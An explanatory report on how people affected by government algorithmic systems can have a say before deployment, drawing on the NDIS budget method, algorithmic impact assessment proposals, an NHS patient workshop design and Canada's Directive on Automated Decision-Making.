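# Giving people a say before an AI system is used on them

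## What it means to have a say before an AI system is used on you

Governments and employers use AI systems to screen families for child-protection investigations, rank visa applications, flag welfare claims and watch streets. People who lose out can often seek redress by appealing, asking for a correction or claiming compensation. Fewer procedures give people a say earlier, while the agency or employer is still deciding what to build and whether to use it. Some of these are mostly paperwork, such as the algorithmic impact assessment, which examines a system's likely effects on people in a structured written form. Others require an agency to answer the public's comments before a rule becomes binding, and a few include a veto.

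*Standing before deployment* is a recognised right or role that gives people a hearing before anyone uses an AI system on them. The phrase covers more than the right to sue, which lawyers also call standing. Deployment begins when a system is first used on real cases, so a pilot counts. Affected people are those the system monitors or makes or informs decisions about. Staff who operate the system count only if their employer also uses it on them.

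### A budget formula in Australia

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 750,000 disabled people, and the agency that runs it is about to change how it sets their budgets. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) describes the new procedure, which starts with adults in April 2027 and should reach everyone by December 2030. An assessor holds a guided conversation with the participant and records how much help they need in 12 areas of life. The assessor also uses a questionnaire about home circumstances and, for some people, more detailed assessments. A set of rules called the budget method then converts the answers into a budget.

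Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, reported for Guardian Australia that managers told staff at an internal briefing that they would be unable to change the computer-generated budget. Staff could only accept the assessment behind it or ask for a new one. Software already helps to draft plans today, but staff can amend the drafts. An agency spokesperson replied that "it is not an automated system", since trained assessors will conduct the assessments. Both descriptions can be right, because a person gathers the inputs and a formula sets the budget. It is debatable whether such a formula counts as AI, but the distinction makes little difference to someone living on that budget.

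If the budget comes out too low, the participant can ask for an internal review and then go to an outside body, the Administrative Review Tribunal. According to the department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), reviewers will ask whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether officials applied the budget method correctly, and they can arrange a replacement assessment. The department maintains that the tribunal's legal role stays the same, but managers at the briefing, citing legal advice, told staff that the tribunal can rewrite a plan today and in future could only order the agency to assess the person again. Lyons (2025), in *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*, reported that executives confirmed to a Senate hearing in December 2025 that most participants would lose any outside appeal against their total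 funding. In the year to June 2025, the tribunal received 7,132 new NDIS cases, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of them. Even on the department's more generous account, the tribunal applies the formula without considering whether it is a good one.

Before launch, officials can still rewrite the method, so someone who thinks it gives everyone with a fluctuating condition less than they are due can argue the point to them once. The department took comments from 23 January to 6 March 2026, and in its July report, *NDIS Rules* (2026), counted 1,518 people and organisations who responded. That count does not show how much of a say they had.

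### Five features of standing

The answer depends on five features, any of which can be present while others are missing.

*Notice* means that affected people learn about a system while somebody can still change it. NDIS participants had notice, but residents of Pittsburgh did not. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against algorithms, describes how the city experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a public report disclosed it.

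*Usable information* is enough detail, in a form people can follow, for them to work out what the system would do to them. The first NDIS consultation didn't provide this, because the department left out the draft rules on assessment and on the budget method, which together decide how much money each person gets. Amaze, an autism organisation, said in its *Submission to New Framework Planning consultation* (2026) that this made it difficult to contribute meaningfully. A second round, the department's *New Framework Planning and NDIS Supports Consultation* (2026), ran from 19 August to 14 October. It covered both missing subjects and came with simplified summaries, sign-language videos and a sample plan. The department still held back the budget calculations pending more testing, and promised drafts of all eight new rules for later in the year.

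A *forum* is a place where people can put their views on record for the decision-makers. The department accepted survey answers, written and audio submissions, and emails. In the second round, it also accepted phone calls. This is consultation in the strict sense, which means asking for views without promising that they will decide the matter.

The *duty to respond* is an obligation to state publicly what became of each substantive objection, and why. The department published a table of answers, *NDIS rules* (2026). Some of the answers are clear. For instance, participants may bring a support person to the assessment, and interpreters will remain available. For four of the table's six themes, though, part of the answer is that the department has shared the feedback with the agency. When respondents asked to choose their own assessor, the department replied that assessors would be trained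 and accredited, but didn't say whether participants could choose one.

The last feature is a *power to stop*, which means that affected people, or a body answerable to them, have the authority to prevent or suspend deployment. The consultations did not offer NDIS participants this power.

The best-known scheme for sorting such arrangements is Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. It ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result, though Arnstein acknowledged that the real world might have 150. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation. Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism", because people can speak but officials keep the decision. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are at the top. Arnstein called consultation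 on its own a sham, because officials can ignore the opinions they ask for. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places users of most AI systems at informing or consultation at best. The ladder measures only power, so a council with a veto but no usable information would rank high on it, even though it might approve everything.

### Why speak before launch

Much of the case for giving people a say beforehand rests on how hard it is for them to see when these systems affect them. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), some British councils used software to pick out benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and the extra checks delayed some people's claims without their knowledge. A claimant whose money comes late has little reason to suspect an algorithm, and finding a pattern requires comparing many cases. In Missouri, Johnson and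 colleagues report, legal aid organisations and outside researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled out assessments so that the coalition could estimate how a care-allocation algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. No patient could have made that estimate alone, and the coalition made it while the algorithm was still a proposal.

Software also repeats its errors, so a bad rule affects everyone the agency serves, while a harsh caseworker harms only the people on one caseload. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says AI decisions can affect the lives of tens of millions of low-income Americans. Winning an appeal fixes one case but can leave the rule in place. But using the same rule for everyone should make mistakes easier to fix, since officials who find one could correct every case at once.

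Remedies offered after an AI system has been used mostly don't undo the harm. Johnson and colleagues found that in the majority of cases where an organisation dropped an algorithm after deployment, it did not revisit the decisions the algorithm had already shaped. Rejected job applications, for example, stayed rejected. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut, and nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. After street protests, British exam boards did withdraw every grade an algorithm had assigned to school-leavers. But grades are easy to reissue, while a later payment can't replace the care that a disabled person went without. Going to court is also slow and expensive. The lawyers for Idaho's home-care recipients spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement.

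Affected people also know things that designers do not. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Arnstein reports that the two sides agreed to drop the classes and set up credit institutions. The NDIS responses contain similar knowledge. People worried that an assessor would meet them on a good day. Some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents feared that officials would read cultural obligations to family as an unlimited capacity to give care.

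Mushkani and colleagues draw on democratic theory to argue that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people they affect. This argument would hold even if those people had nothing new to tell anyone. It is probably the easiest of these arguments to abuse, because an agency can claim to have included people's input by holding a meeting. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials told a mostly hostile crowd that its presence was an example of participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic.

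### What early voice costs

Delay can also harm people. The department describes current NDIS planning as inconsistent, slow and costly, and its decision to move the start from mid-2026 to April 2027 keeps participants under that system for most of another year. The 73% figure is also a reason not to wait, since it suggests that planners with discretion often get things wrong (though people appeal when they have reason to, so it is weak evidence about the average plan). Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that abandoning a well-designed system can deprive people of real benefits. But consultation causes harmful delay mainly when officials leave it until the end, and an agency can consult while it is still building and testing, which the NDIS agency was doing through much of 2026 anyway.

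A harder problem is that the people who respond may not represent those affected. Of the 317 organisations in the first NDIS consultation, most were disability service providers, whose income depends on participants' budgets. A provider that speaks for participants is a proxy that shares only some of their interests. Among the 1,201 individuals who responded, 47% were participants, or roughly 560 people out of 750,000. This problem can't be fully solved, but closing the forum would not silence organised interests. Chappidi and Singh note that many stakeholder exercises involve only parties with a commercial tie to the system. Those parties would still have their meetings if the forum closed. Officials can at least publish who responded, as the department did, and seek out the people who didn't.

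Some of the people an AI system will affect cannot be consulted beforehand because nobody can identify them yet, such as those who will apply for a visa in five years or walk past a camera next spring. This is a small problem for the NDIS, where hundreds of thousands of the people concerned already have plans, but a considerable one for border control and street surveillance. Past applicants and current residents can give a reasonable idea of what later ones will face, but their agreement cannot bind anyone who comes after them.

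Lay people can lose an argument they should have won because they lack technical knowledge, which ought to worry defenders of participation. Arnstein gives an example from Providence, Rhode Island, where black representatives on an elected citizens' group objected that the city had proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. An official answered with a long technical account of land costs. Most of the residents could not follow it, and the group endorsed the plan. Advisers of their own would help, and the Missouri coalition shows what such advisers can do. Some of the most important questions, however, are not technical. The Federation of American Scientists urges state leaders to ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how, and people don't need statistics to have a view on that. In the NDIS case, the respondents did not understand the calculation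 simply because the department had not shown it to them.

### What counts as a result

A hearing can end in one of four ways for the system at issue:

1. **No change.** The Providence group endorsed the playgrounds exactly as the city had proposed them.
2. **Changed paperwork only.** The NDIS department promised clearer documents in more formats.
3. **Changed design or scope.** Denver replaced consumer education with credit institutions.
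4. **Launch refused or system withdrawn.** Oregon halted a tool that predicted child maltreatment.

Real cases can be hard to place on this scale. Oregon's decision came two weeks after an Associated Press story and an inquiry from a US senator, four years into the pilot, so it is not evidence for any procedure before launch. The department's consultation page, *NDIS rules* (2026), presents the NDIS delay as a decision taken "following consultation". But a later start date does not change the system itself, and unless the final rules depart from the original plan in ways that respondents asked for, the result so far is changed paperwork. It is also unclear how much the consultation caused the delay, since testing was unfinished, the rules needed the agreement of state and territory governments, and the leaked briefing had already drawn public criticism.

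Few AI systems appear to be stopped before launch, but public records would show few even if it were common. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation abandoned a system. In 77 of those (85%), it did so after deployment; only 5% ended at the proposal stage. The repository depends on public reports, so it misses plans that an agency quietly shelves after hearing objections. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, searched directly for cancelled government systems. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) gives their total as 61 across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, which includes only cancellations that left a trace. Even for known cancellations, the reason is often missing, since Johnson and colleagues found that relatively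 few owners explained publicly why they had withdrawn an algorithm.

Agencies also choose which systems to consult on, where the law lets them. Consultation may look powerful because an agency opens up only the projects on which it is ready to give way, or useless because an agency holds hearings to defend software it has already bought. An agency that expects a hostile reception may never propose the system, in which case the procedure has worked but nobody can count the effect. For these reasons, comparing systems that went through a hearing with systems that did not reveals little about what the hearing did. Descriptions of a system from before and after its hearing, together with an official's stated reason for the difference, are narrower but more dependable evidence.

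## Algorithmic impact assessments and the place of affected people in them

People can tell whether objections changed an AI system only if someone described the system before its launch. The usual proposal is for the agency that wants the system to write an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). Affected people may help write the assessment, or it may only mention them. The idea of an AIA comes from American environmental law, where the public had a fairly large role.

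### The environmental model

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires federal agencies to examine how a project such as a highway would affect "the quality of the human environment" before they build, fund or permit it. If the effects are significant, the agency must publish an environmental impact statement. Under the government-wide rules in force from 1978 to 2025, the agency asked the public what the statement should cover, published a draft, took comments and answered them in the final version. People living near the route therefore had notice, information and a forum, and the agency had something close to a duty to respond to them.

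The National Environmental Policy Act did not give affected people the power to stop a project. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court held that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency that has properly described the damage a project would do may still go ahead with it, unless some other law prevents it.

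People's leverage came mostly from the courts. Opponents who thought a statement had missed something could sue, and a judge could make the agency redo it. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of impact assessments in five fields by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes how litigation, legislation and scholarship widened the range of effects that statements consider. A single statement may now cover chemical pollution, archaeology, traffic, public health and whether the affected communities have suffered environmental harm before.

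It is harder to say how often public comments changed a project. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), the proposal that did most to apply the model to algorithms, credits environmental impact statements with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. That is evidence about officials' attitudes, and it doesn't show that any project changed. The paper also describes a failure in Corpus Christi, Texas, where the assessment did not anticipate that a highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later won redress, a multi-million-dollar settlement, by bringing a complaint.

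The model has also become weaker since 2018, so anyone who wants a NEPA for algorithms now has to specify which version they mean. In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish a statement and, for most projects, limited its length to 150 pages. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway for Utah oil, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers. The railway's regulator did not have to examine the extra drilling and refining that the line might bring, and the court added that a project could keep its approval even if its statement was flawed. In the same year the White House withdrew the government-wide rules, and several departments, including Interior, stopped requiring a round of comments on draft statements. The Act still requires agencies to invite comments when they announce a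 statement, but a draft is much easier to criticise than an announcement. Agencies also have less reason to fear a lawsuit if they ignore the comments.

### The 2018 proposal

Reisman and colleagues wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, at a time when American agencies were adopting automated decision systems with little public notice. The data company Palantir, for example, gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire. The proposal would have brought that discussion forward, to a point before the police had started using the software:

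1. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", so that people can object if it leaves out something important, such as software that assigns children to schools.
2. It discloses each system it has or wants, with the purpose, reach, rules for internal use and timetable.
3. It assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and explains how it will deal with any problems.
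4. It plans how outside researchers will examine the system once it is running, for instance within six months.
5. The public comments on all of this, either in stages or in one round.
6. The public can challenge the agency before an oversight body or a court.
7. The agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge.

The agency would make its disclosures before it finally decided to use the system and, if it was buying one, before it signed the contract, while it could still make demands of the vendor. Reisman and colleagues want agencies to insist that vendors waive trade secrecy over anything related to accountability, including test results and evidence of unequal effects on different groups, and a refusal would itself be useful information for the agency.

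Affected people take part mainly through public comment, but the agency should also talk to communities while it is writing the self-assessment, before the formal comment period. Communities should also be able to suggest researchers they trust. Reisman and colleagues warn that outside review could burden researchers and the communities they work with with unpaid work. They suggest that governments fund an independent oversight office and pay auditors.

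The challenge period is the most ambitious part. People could use it against an agency that hid a system, accepted excessive claims of secrecy or wrote a poor assessment. The proposal says they should also be able to block a system that fails to benefit affected communities. This goes well beyond NEPA, because a judge would have to consider whether the system benefits people as well as whether the agency followed the required procedure. The proposal doesn't explain how a judge would measure that benefit, or what should happen when a system helps some of the people it affects and harms others. With a test this vague, the power to block a system could be very strong or almost useless, depending on the court.

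### Following one system through

In 2015, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, asked for bids for a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse required a visit. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, note that experts have audited the resulting risk score several times, but that no rule required the county to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The case still helps show what such an assessment would involve.

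A law or government policy can trigger an assessment, as with Canada's federal directive and the EU's fundamental rights assessment. So can a purchase, or harm on a scale that officials can't ignore. Each trigger misses some systems. If only purchases count, for example, a donated system like the one in New Orleans is not assessed. Families in Allegheny would normally have no part in triggering an assessment, because they would not know there was anything to assess.

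The next step is scoping, when the county decides what to assess. It could assess only the statistical model, or it could include the records behind the model and the staff who read the scores. Those records came from mental health, criminal justice and other agencies and sometimes covered several generations of a family. A mother who once sought psychiatric treatment could ask at this stage whether that record will count against her, while the county could still leave the data out. Under the old NEPA rules, scoping was public. Reisman and colleagues would let people dispute the agency's general definition of an automated system, but the agency would draft the description of each system before the public saw it.

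Someone then has to identify the impacts. The Allegheny tool predicted whether a child would be reported again if staff set the first report aside, and whether the child would end up in foster care if they investigated. A technical assessor might check how often these predictions were wrong, and whether they were wrong more often for Black families. Parents might worry more about an investigator coming to their door, or about asking for help from a public agency that will keep a record of the request. Affected people have the most to add at this stage, but they are also easiest to leave out of it, because an assessor can produce a respectable table of error rates without speaking to any of them.

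The next step is mitigation, in which the county might remove some data, change the score at which staff must act, or decide that the risk is acceptable. Families can help judge whether a remedy would work, but only if they see it before the county has settled on it. A duty to respond to objections would be particularly valuable here, because without one, a parent who objected to the use of old psychiatric records might never learn whether anyone considered removing them.

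Rules on publishing impact assessments vary. American federal agencies must publish their privacy impact assessments, while Reisman and colleagues point out that Europe's data protection assessments are not shared with the public. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have let companies decide whether to publish theirs. Even a published assessment gives people little say if it appears after the contract is signed.

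Finally, someone reviews the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call the reviewer a *forum*, a body that can question whoever made the assessment, pass judgement and order changes. The forum is usually separate from the developer in environmental assessment, but in privacy and human rights assessments the agency or company often judges its own work. Families could have a say at this stage through seats on the reviewing body or a right to appeal to it, but they have neither when an organisation reviews itself.

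*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects in which affected people, their representatives or frontline practitioners had a documented way to influence decisions. They helped define the problem in 85 projects, and took part in design in 24, in developing the model in nine and in deployment in 33 (a project could count at several stages). Early involvement is therefore feasible, but the catalogue can't show how common it is, because Mushkani deliberately collected projects with participation and searched mainly in English and German. Only six of the 131 were public consultations, the form that most assessment proposals rely on.

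### How impacts drift away from harms

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an agency can do everything on this list and still miss the damage, because an "impact" is something that officials, companies and experts have agreed to measure in place of the harm itself. Data & Society gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where different error rates for men and women are an impact, and the harm is that someone unfairly doesn't get the job. Agencies often need this substitute because they can't compare thousands of individual misfortunes without some common measure. Problems start when everyone forgets that it is a substitute and works on improving the measure.

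Facebook's human rights assessment in Myanmar shows how much the impacts listed in an assessment can differ from the harms people suffer. In 2018 the company worked with a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to examine its part in a conflict that had forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants followed international human rights standards and reported impacts on security, privacy and freedom of expression, including the risk that Facebook might fail to identify and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis. After the refugees had fled, Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, partly because of the assessment and partly because of public pressure.

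Accuracy tests also miss some harms. A face recognition system can harm people by misidentifying them, and several Americans have gone to jail after a false match. But it can also harm people when it works perfectly, for instance by discouraging them from attending a protest. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma. Engineers can find many of the errors themselves, but they probably have to ask the people who live in a neighbourhood what an accurate system would do to it.

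It is hard to know whether an assessment has found all the important harms, because checking would require a list of those harms, which the assessment was supposed to provide. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the *assessor's regress*. They conclude that no regulator, company, community or outside investigator can break it alone, and that these groups have to reach a consensus, within a process where a forum has the authority to demand changes.

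The proposal to seek agreement on what counts as harm is less convincing than the diagnosis behind it. A vendor and the families it scores may never agree, and a process that waits for consensus gives the better-funded side a reason to hold out. A forum with authority can settle the dispute without consensus, as courts do. Affected people may be better off with a guaranteed hearing there than with an invitation to reach agreement with the agency.

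Crude measurements can also achieve more than the critique suggests. In the Gender Shades project, researchers showed that commercial face recognition was least accurate for dark-skinned women. Metcalf and colleagues report that in a follow-up a year later, the audited products were significantly less biased than unaudited ones. Publicity was enough to bring this about, although the researchers measured only error rates and had no power to order changes. However, the products were already on sale, and companies could fix the harm the researchers measured without giving up the product. Publicity about error rates would do less for someone who objects to face recognition altogether.

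Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, considers how people carry out a legal duty to assess a system. Only the system's makers have the information and expertise to assess it, so they will always have some discretion, and the regulator needs their cooperation. Selbst distinguishes two goals of assessment. The first is to make firms consider social effects early and reduce them, but firms' desire to avoid liability and make money will interfere with this, at least in the short term. The second is to record what developers decided and why, so that later policymakers can learn from it. This can succeed even if many firms comply half-heartedly.

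Metcalf and colleagues describe a similar danger, *legal endogeneity*, in which organisations gradually come to define for themselves what compliance with a law means. A company that reviews its own assessments can end up just confirming that it made them. Selbst's modest hope for good records is reasonable. Such records could help a future legislature or a claimant in court, but they offer much less to someone the system will score next month.

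### A workshop for patients

A British design tries to deal with several of these problems by involving patients in the assessment and making access to valuable data depend on it. The National Health Service (NHS) was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans that companies and researchers could use to develop AI. *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, set out a process that applicants would have to complete before they could use the images. The institute developed the design with the NHS AI Lab, the health service's programme for speeding up the safe adoption of AI. The team reviewed existing research and interviewed twenty stakeholders, according to *Event round-up*, a report by the trade association techUK on a talk about the project.

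Applicants begin with a questionnaire, which should take a team two to three hours to discuss. They describe the best and worst outcomes their project could have, who is most likely to be harmed, how serious each harm would be, and how hard it would be to detect and put right. A data access committee run by the NHS then turns away applicants who haven't answered seriously.

Each remaining team presents its work at a workshop modelled on a citizens' jury, in which members of the public question experts and reach a judgement. Patients and other members of the public examine the team's scenarios and can add harms that it missed. An NHS rapporteur records the discussion. Participants later check the record and review the team's plans for reducing harm, and the team revises its assessment. The committee receives the revised assessment and the rapporteur's account, then decides whether to grant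 access. The finished assessment goes online.

The separate account of the workshop is a clever feature, because a developer who wrote the only account for the committee could leave out awkward objections. The committee can also refuse access to the data, which gives the developer a practical reason to take the patients seriously. The NHS would organise the workshops centrally, which should help the developers who told the institute they struggled to reach as many patients as they would like.

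Patients still do not decide anything. The NHS committee could grant access even if everyone in the workshop objected. Refusal would block only the use of NHS images, so a developer with another source of scans could carry on. The institute also acknowledges that data access committees have tended to concentrate on privacy and the rights of the people in the data, and that this one would need wider expertise. The workshop takes place when a team asks for data, possibly years before a hospital uses the product, so participants would be judging a plan. A plan is easier to change than a finished product, but nobody can yet see how radiologists will behave with the software. The participants may not be the patients whose scans it will eventually read, so they act partly as proxies for future patients.

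The institute said it had designed the process but not yet tested it, and the imaging platform did not exist when it published. The NHS planned a trial from spring 2022 using existing collections, such as its database of Covid-19 chest images. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, labels the wider programme as completed but still describes the assessment as "being trialled". The page gives no results, so it is unclear whether any developer changed a product, or failed to get data, because of what patients said.

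*A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service Artificial Intelligence Lab* drew on 1,021 documents and 85 interviews. It found that the Lab made important contributions to national policy and regulation, but that shifting objectives, limited capacity and a poor fit with what services needed held back implementation. Any assessment that depends on a temporary programme to run its workshops faces the same risks, and a legal duty would be harder to drop when priorities changed.

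### When the system changes after approval

Software often changes after an agency has described what it plans to use, whereas a highway stays more or less where the agency said it would put it. A vendor may replace the underlying model, or the agency may retrain it on newer records, lower the score needed to trigger an investigation, or use it on a different group of people. Staff can also change the system's effects without touching the code, if they first treat a score as one opinion among several and later follow it automatically.

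This limits what any assessment before launch can establish. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* notes that an early assessment has to rely on previous uses, test results and accounts of how developers built the system, while an assessment after deployment can examine what the system has caused. If the county lowered its threshold a year after the launch, the families who would then receive a visit would have had no chance to comment on that decision. Environmental law had a milder version of this problem, since an agency can redesign a bridge only so many times. The law required agencies to supplement a statement if they substantially changed a project that was still under way.

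Both AIA designs provide for later review. Reisman and colleagues would reopen comment and challenge with each renewal, but they would allow a minimal update if neither the system nor its setting had changed significantly. The agency would presumably be the first to decide whether a change was significant, and an agency that expects trouble has an incentive to call it minor. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's process, a major model update or a new use should prompt a review, and the committee can require some teams to return after a set period to keep their access. The committee therefore keeps some influence over developers, but patients keep less, because the seven steps leave the revision to the project team and do not mention a second workshop.

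The comparison with highways should encourage people who want more control in one respect, because software is easier to withdraw than a bridge if the assessment turns out to be wrong. An agency can switch software off in an afternoon if it has kept enough staff to do the work without it. Approval could therefore expire automatically, and the agency would then have to make its case again to the people affected, with evidence from real use. Reisman and colleagues suggest a two-year cycle that comes close to this, but they do not say that a system must go offline if the agency misses the date.

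## Canada's directive and what a department must do before launch

Canada's federal government made algorithmic impact assessments compulsory for its own departments in 2019, a year after Reisman and colleagues published their proposal. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued the rule as the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and its staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain it. Before a department uses software to help decide who gets a visa or a benefit, it must answer a long questionnaire, publish the result and adopt safeguards based on the score.

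The directive is an instruction from the government to its own officials, and it gives applicants no way to enforce it. Parliament has not passed a general AI law. In *SCITUS*, a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, Etemad (2026) reports that the country's main AI bill died in January 2025 and that the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce a successor.

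### The fourth review

The Secretariat reviews the directive every two years, and its fourth review led to an amended version in June 2025. According to Etemad, systems that departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025 had to comply with it by 24 June 2026. That deadline has passed, so the amended version now applies to older systems too.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed changes to the directive, and the Secretariat's later guidance shows that it adopted several of them. Departments must now approve the assessment as well as complete it. The review proposed that the assistant deputy minister, the senior official who runs the programme, give this approval. Departments must publish the assessment on the Open Government Portal, a single federal website, and they have a second reporting duty. The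 review proposed that this be a summary of how the system's use was fair, effective and transparent, which the assistant deputy minister would approve and send to the Secretariat before launch. The questionnaire now covers how well the system performs for people with different identity factors, such as age, race or disability.

The 2023 version exempted the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other agents of Parliament. The Secretariat no longer lists them as exempt, so the directive probably covers them now. The review also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, including emotion recognition, but the Secretariat intended it for separate policies on digital services. The draft is a good but imperfect guide to the details of the final text. For example, peer review was subsection 6.3.6 in the draft and is now 6.3.7.

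### Which systems count

A department whose system falls outside the directive has no assessment to publish. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, the directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which deals with almost every adult in the country, is excluded because of its founding Act. The armed forces are also excluded, though the defence ministry is covered.

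Within those institutions, the directive applies to software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The software doesn't have to be AI or make the final decision. A program counts if it gives an officer a fraud score, summarises an applicant's file or picks the job candidates who get an interview. The same protection extends to federal employees and to people outside Canada, such as visa applicants.

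The directive doesn't cover software that only does a calculation or applies a clear rule already written into law, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement. The Secretariat's example is a minimum age of 18. The exemption is sensible for an age limit, but governments can also write rules into law for decisions that would otherwise take judgement. A Canadian department with a formula like Australia's budget method in its regulations could argue that its software only did a calculation.

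The directive covers pilots whose results contribute to decisions about real people, but not tests on sample data. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department modifies them significantly, for instance by using them on a new group of people. Retraining a model counts as such a change only if it significantly affects the system's analytical capabilities or functioning. The department makes that judgement first, and the American proposal has the same weakness.

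The directive doesn't apply to national security systems, although the Secretariat asks departments to follow as much of it as they can without harming national security. A department can also ask a government review board for an exception to any requirement, if its assistant deputy minister and chief information officer approve the request first. The guide describes no way for anyone outside government to learn about the request or object to it.

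### Two assessments, one publication

Departments complete the assessment twice. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated in May 2026, tells teams to fill in the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase to learn which safeguards they need. They complete it again before launch to check that their answers describe the system they built. They must publish the second version in English and French.

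This order helps officials, who learn early whether they will need to find an outside expert or get a minister's approval. It is much less useful to affected people, who may first see the assessment when the design is finished. Neither the 2023 directive nor the draft amendments set a minimum interval between publication and launch, so a department could publish the assessment and start using the system on the same day.

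After launch, the department must review the assessment on a schedule it sets itself and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or have a high score, but the approval doesn't expire if a review is late.

### Peer review

The questionnaire puts each system on one of four levels, from little impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). From Level II upwards, the department must arrange a peer review, in which experts examine the assessment and the documents behind it. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert at Levels II and III. Level IV requires at least two, who write independent reports.

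Reviewers normally need five years of relevant work experience, either in a technical field or in a field such as ethics or privacy. They can come from another part of government, a university, a company, an advocacy group or a trade union. The department chooses them and may pay them. The Secretariat lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and asks departments to keep payments fair and document them.

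The reviewer first checks the questionnaire. If the answers don't match the evidence and the assessment needs updating, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem, because the other requirements depend on the impact level. This check is probably the directive's best protection against a department that understates its risks. The reviewer then examines the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself, and separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months.

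The project lead prepares a response to the review, and the assistant deputy minister considers both before deciding whether to proceed. An expert who finds a major issue can't block the launch. But the department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live, and few officials will want to publish an expert's advice against launching.

### What the level decides

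The table shows how the main safeguards vary. It follows the draft in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), except for the first row, which comes from the current peer review guide.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
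| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also directs them to a published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation of a refusal | General explanation, published online | Reasons given to the client | Reasons given to the client | Reasons given to the client |
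| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | Same as Level I | Also technical, and repeated | Same as Level III |

The most important differences between Levels II and III are the same in the draft and the older rules. The 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision from Level III upwards. It also required approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, at Level III and from the Treasury Board at Level IV. According to the current questionnaire page, human involvement still rises with the level.

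The department tells clients online, in person, by post or by phone that an automated system will make or help make the decision. A permit applicant therefore learns about the software when it is about to process their application, not before the department deploys it. The notice may help them challenge the result later, but it comes too late for them to influence the design.

Human involvement is also a weaker safeguard than it seems if officers nearly always accept what the software recommends. The Secretariat proposed that departments record when staff override a system, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use this information to correct problems. These records could show whether officers were exercising any judgement, but only after launch.

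### How the scoring works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. According to the Secretariat, they are divided as follows:

- project: 10 questions, 22 points
- system: 9 questions, 17 points
- algorithm: 9 questions, 15 points
- decision: 1 question, 8 points
- impact: 20 questions, 52 points
- data: 16 questions, 55 points

The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health, income and whether a decision can be reversed. Somewhat oddly, the data a system uses can add more to its score than everything the system might do to people.

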